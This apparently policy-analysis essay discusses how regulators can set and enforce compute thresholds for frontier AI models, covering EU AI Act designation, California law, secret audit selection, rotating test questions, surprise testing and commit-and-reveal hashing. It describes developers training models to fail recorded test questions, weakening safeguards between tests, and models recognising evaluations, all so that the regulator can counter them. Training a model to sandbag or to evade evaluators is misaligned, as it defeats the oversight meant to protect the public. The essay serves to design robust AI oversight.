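| Digital fingerprint first, test later | The fingerprint at once, the questions after retirement | Hidden changes by the regulator | Old questions help developers prepare | No AI regulator appears to use it |

### A public line with designation

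The EU's compute threshold only creates a presumption about what a model can do. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, can also have high impact capabilities, but someone has to show that it does because the presumption doesn't apply.

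The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure:

1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. The condition is high-impact capabilities, so on this wording a developer whose own tests revealed them would have to notify even below 10^25 FLOP.
2. With the notification, the developer may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The developer has to prove this, and if the Commission isn't persuaded, the stricter duties apply.
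3. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel. It can also designate a model that the developer should have notified but didn't.
4. Six months after a designation, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new and detailed reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months.
5. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk and keeps it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

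To designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the act. The first criteria listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and training compute. The annex also covers the kinds of input and output a model handles, its benchmark results, and its reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

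The annex gives these criteria no weights, so a developer can't calculate whether the Commission will designate its model. This makes it risky to stop just below 10^25 FLOP, but it also makes planning harder for developers that aren't trying to stay under the threshold. Developers are still better off than the passengers subject to the secret annex in the Heinrich case, because the criteria are public and a developer receives a decision that it can challenge.

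By early December 2026, there was no official record of the Commission designating any model under the AI Act. A lack of advisers is unlikely to be the reason, since the scientific panel has 60 independent experts, according to Uuk's *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026). In February, Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) reported that an internal document had listed further rules on the designation criteria as a low priority for the year. The Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August, and it prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls a "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

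A designation power that is never used may not deter anyone. In the earlier example, a duty costing $10 million led developers to shrink training runs of up to 1.33 times the threshold, and a 50% chance of designation lowered that limit to 1.23. If developers think the chance is only 10%, the limit is 1.31, almost the same as with no designation.

The Commission designated ChatGPT in August under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines. According to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*, OpenAI reported about 159 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function, well above that law's threshold of 45 million. Designation under the Digital Services Act confirms that a service has crossed a published threshold, whereas the AI Act also allows the designation of models that fall below one.

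The Commission can also change the compute threshold through a delegated act. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and some EU governments had called for an update but the Commission had not committed to one.

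### Leaving updates to the legislature

California has no comparable power. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the drafters removed both that power and the bill's coverage of models below the compute threshold to address opponents' concerns. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must review the evidence each year and advise the legislature whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

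The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027, and the legislature can ignore it. California bills normally take effect the January after they pass, so a new definition based on the report would probably not apply before 2028.

When a legislature sets the threshold, elected representatives have to decide publicly whom the law covers. A company that dislikes the threshold has to lobby a whole legislature instead of one official. This protects the threshold from hidden revision but makes a quick response to drift or avoidance unlikely.

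### A line that follows the largest run

A legislature could avoid some of these updates by writing a formula into the law. Kumar and Manning studied a moving threshold set at a tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far. In their example, the regulator updates the threshold every three months.

The next table compares this rule with fixed thresholds, using Kumar and Manning's median forecasts. The fixed-threshold figures are approximate because they come from subtracting each year's cumulative total from the next.

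| Year | New models above 10^25 FLOP | New models above 10^26 FLOP | New models within a tenth of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 32 | 17 | 15 |
| 2027 | 40 | 23 | 16 |
| 2028 | 48 | 34 | 15 |

The moving threshold keeps the regulator's workload steady, but the size of that workload can't be forecast precisely. Kumar and Manning's 90% interval is 6 to 35 models a year. When they tested their method on past data, the median forecast was 9 models for both 2021 and 2022, but the actual numbers were 19 and 16, so a regulator would be wise to hire enough staff for twice the forecast.

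The formula doesn't address small models becoming more capable, and it makes the gap between the threshold and the compute needed for a given ability grow faster. At the rates of change used earlier, an ability that needs exactly the threshold amount today will need only a twelfth of the new threshold in a year. If the largest run today took 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26, and by Anthropic's count most of its Claude models from 2026 would still fall below it.

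If the threshold depended on the size of the largest training run, one developer's figures would determine every other developer's duties. A company that overstated its largest run would raise the threshold and might exempt its own smaller models from regulation, so the regulator would have to audit that figure carefully. The regulator would also have to publish the new threshold each quarter, which would reveal how much compute the leading developer used. Rounding the threshold would partly conceal this. Neither the EU nor the three American states with frontier AI laws use such a formula.

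### Keeping the choice of whom to check secret

Tax authorities publish the rules for what people owe but not how they choose whom to audit. Under section 6103(b)(2) of the US tax code, the government need not disclose its standards for selecting tax returns for examination, or the data used to set those standards, if the Treasury secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement. Someone who knew how large a deduction had to be to attract an audit could claim a false one just below that amount.

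An AI regulator could similarly publish the duties and keep secret what prompts it to examine a model. It might look for benchmark scores far higher than a model's reported compute would predict. Suppose 50 models lie just below the threshold, five of them are dangerous, and the regulator can test ten. Choosing at random, it would find one dangerous model on average. With a good secret indicator, it might find four. Once developers knew the indicator, they could stop publishing those scores, and the regulator would do little better than choosing at random.

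The Commission already keeps some of its choices private. It sent its first formal information requests under the AI Act on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It has not named the developers it asked about safety and security. It did explain that it contacted more than 30 others because they had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined its informal talks.

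The law limits this kind of secrecy. Section 6103 covers only taxes, so a federal AI regulator would need a similar statute or would have to rely on the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 7(E) of that act protects law enforcement techniques, and also guidelines whose disclosure could reasonably be expected to help people circumvent the law, but only in records compiled for law enforcement purposes. Agencies once read another exemption to cover a wider range of internal rules, but the Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011). An agency that tests models for research and has no enforcement role might therefore struggle to keep its criteria secret. State regulators must follow their own states' records laws.

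These provisions also protect only the regulator's choice of whom to check. The regulator can't punish a developer for matching a secret indicator, and it still has to prove a breach of a published duty. In a freedom-of-information case, a judge can inspect the withheld records privately, which offers some protection against abuse. EU institutions can refuse to release documents if disclosure would undermine an inspection, investigation or audit, unless an overriding public interest requires it. But the Commission has to give reasons for its decisions, so it could withhold its reasons for first looking at a model but would have to explain why it designated the model.

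### Fresh questions and surprise timing

Once a regulator has chosen a model, it has to keep the developer from preparing for the questions. Drawing them at random from a large pool helps for a while. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 questions and each test uses 100. A developer that records them has seen 10% of the pool after one test and about 19% after two. If its model can do 60% of the tasks but the developer trains it to fail every question it has seen, the model will score about

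0.60 × 0.81 ≈ 49%

on the third test, just below a trigger of 50%.

If evaluators retire each question after use, developers can't use past questions to train a model to fail the next test. At an assumed $1,000 per question, replacing 100 questions would cost $100,000 each time, and the new ones would have to be about as difficult as the old. Evaluators could include a few old questions in each test to check for such training. A model that does much worse on the old questions than on new ones of similar difficulty has probably been trained to fail them.

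Surprise timing is meant to catch a developer that might run strict safeguards on the day of a test and weaker ones afterwards, perhaps because the weaker ones cost less or annoy fewer customers. If the safeguards are weak for 20% of the year, a single test on a random day has a 20% chance of catching this, and four such tests have a 59% chance. As with Lazear's drivers, this works only if the penalty is large enough for the chance of detection to deter the developer.

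A regulator can test a released model without warning by using ordinary customer accounts, though the developer might recognise the pattern of requests. It usually has to ask for access to an unreleased model. The EU's procedural rules, in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), require a formal decision specifying the access and setting a deadline, so the developer gets some notice. Evaluators who work inside the company could choose when to test.

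### Sharing questions with approved evaluators only

California is the first American state to regulate who may audit AI systems. Governor Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. According to Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, AB 1405 says that from 2029 anyone must register with the state before conducting a covered AI audit. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have a financial interest that could affect their judgement. They also can't assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was responsible at the company for what is being audited.

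SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of auditors called Independent Verification Organizations. They must show expertise in assessing AI risks and report each year on their methods and on funding that might affect their independence. An executive order requires the state to publish the criteria for this tier by 1 May 2027. Neither law requires a developer to commission an audit, but if a model causes harm, a court may take an audit into account.

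These laws determine who may audit, but a regulator would need another rule to reserve test questions for those auditors. The regulator should also keep the number of people with access small. If each person independently has a 1% chance of leaking the questions in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 10% with ten people and 39% with fifty.

The EU has gone further in keeping the developer from seeing the test questions. Its procedural rules allow the Commission to demand access to a model's weights and source code, and to the computers that run it. The Commission can also ask the developer to switch off any logging that would record the tests, where confidentiality requires it, though it would still have to check that the logging was off. It can appoint outside experts from a standing list, after considering whether they have had contracts with AI developers in at least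 the past 12 months.

If a developer could be fined because of a secret test, it has to be able to challenge the test. The EU rules generally let the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts see the Commission's unredacted file, as long as they don't share its contents with the developer. An expert could then point out a faulty question without revealing it to the developer. But the rules don't give access to the Commission's internal documents, and a court may have to decide whether those include test questions.

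Evaluators also need rules on what they can publish. The European Commission's AI Office plans an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside AI companies. Its *Call for participants* asks what these evaluators should be free to publish, on what grounds a developer could redact or delay their findings, and whether reports should state if redacted material affects the conclusions. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that access isn't enough, because safety claims also depend on choices such as when a developer stops testing. Lena would have developers disclose those choices under a public taxonomy, without dictating what they choose. Such disclosure could reveal that an evaluation is weak without revealing its questions.

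### Publishing the test after using it

A regulator that keeps its questions secret could change them to help or hurt a particular company. It can rule out some of this through a method called commit-and-reveal:

1. The regulator puts the questions, the correct answers, the scoring rules and the evaluation trigger in a single file, and adds a long random string of characters.
2. It runs the file through a public formula called a hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a fingerprint of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint. Nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the file, or feasibly create another file with the same one.
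3. The regulator publishes the fingerprint before it tests any models.
4. It tests the models and announces the results, while the questions stay secret.
5. After retiring the test, it publishes the file. Anyone can run the file through the same formula and check that the fingerprint matches.

The random string prevents people from guessing the file's contents. Suppose the file listed only which ten of 100 hazard areas the regulator planned to test. There are about 1.7 × 10^13 possible lists, and a computer that checked a billion per second would find the right list in less than five hours. With a long random string in the file, the search would take too long to be practical.

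A regulator can release its test questions in stages if it publishes a separate fingerprint for each one. It can reveal a sample after the first round of testing and keep using the rest. It can also permanently withhold questions about making weapons and let approved experts check those questions against the published fingerprints in private.

Commit-and-reveal proves only that nobody changed the file. It doesn't show that the questions were good, that the evaluators scored the answers correctly or that a favoured company hadn't seen the test in advance. A dishonest regulator could also publish fingerprints for five different tests and later reveal only the one that suited it. To prevent this, the law could require the regulator to number every fingerprint and eventually account for each one.

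The regulator still has to decide when to retire a test. Retiring it early lets outsiders find mistakes before many models have taken it, but the regulator then has to write new questions more often.

### One possible package

Imagine a regulator that tests every new model above 10^25 FLOP and can designate models below that line. A developer whose model reaches the evaluation trigger can't release it until it has added safeguards, so failing is expensive enough for secret testing to work. The regulator might divide its information like this:

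| Part | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| The compute threshold, how to count compute, and the designation criteria | Public |
| Dangerous abilities, scoring method, evaluation trigger and required safeguards | Public |
| Each developer's compute totals, reported from 3 × 10^24 FLOP upwards | Shared with evaluators |
| How the regulator picks models below the threshold for testing | Withheld; a court can inspect it |
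| Dates of tests on released models | Withheld until the test |
| Test questions | Shared with evaluators; public after retirement, except for weapons questions |
| Fingerprints of the questions | Public before the test |
| Results, number of attempts and testing conditions | Public in summary; shared with evaluators in full |
| Changes to the threshold or trigger, with reasons | Public |

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and reports the total confidentially. The regulator notices that the model does as well on public benchmarks as models trained with three times the compute. The regulator publishes the fingerprint of a new test, and the developer then submits a final version of the model. Licensed evaluators run the test once, with logging switched off. The model succeeds at 13 of 20 tasks, and the trigger is 10. The regulator designates the model and explains why,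 and the developer's outside experts can examine the questions and object.

The testing would require a moderate number of staff. Kumar and Manning's forecasts suggest about 40 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2027, and the regulator might add ten below that threshold. If a team of four needs six weeks per model, it can test about eight a year, so 50 models would require seven teams, or 28 people. The AI Office had more than 125 employees in July, according to Uuk, but most of them have other work.

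This package could still fail. If training efficiency triples each year, a capability that needs 10^25 FLOP today will need less than 3 × 10^24 in about 13 months, and developers will no longer have to report a model that has it. The regulator would have to keep lowering the reporting level or rely on other sources of information. A developer could also understate its compute, or do much of the work in ways the counting method leaves out.

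The tests could give wrong results even if nobody cheats, because a model might recognise them or some questions might be faulty. Outsiders would never see any faulty questions about weapons.

Someone could also leak the questions. To trace a leak, the regulator could give each evaluator a slightly different set and look for models that fail only the questions in one evaluator's set. But a developer with a leaked set could make its model fail a few other questions too, which would make the leak harder to trace.

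The regulator itself might give in to pressure, either by openly raising the threshold or by stopping its tests of models below it without changing any rule. The choice of those models is secret, so outsiders might not notice that testing had stopped unless the law required the regulator to report how many it had tested.
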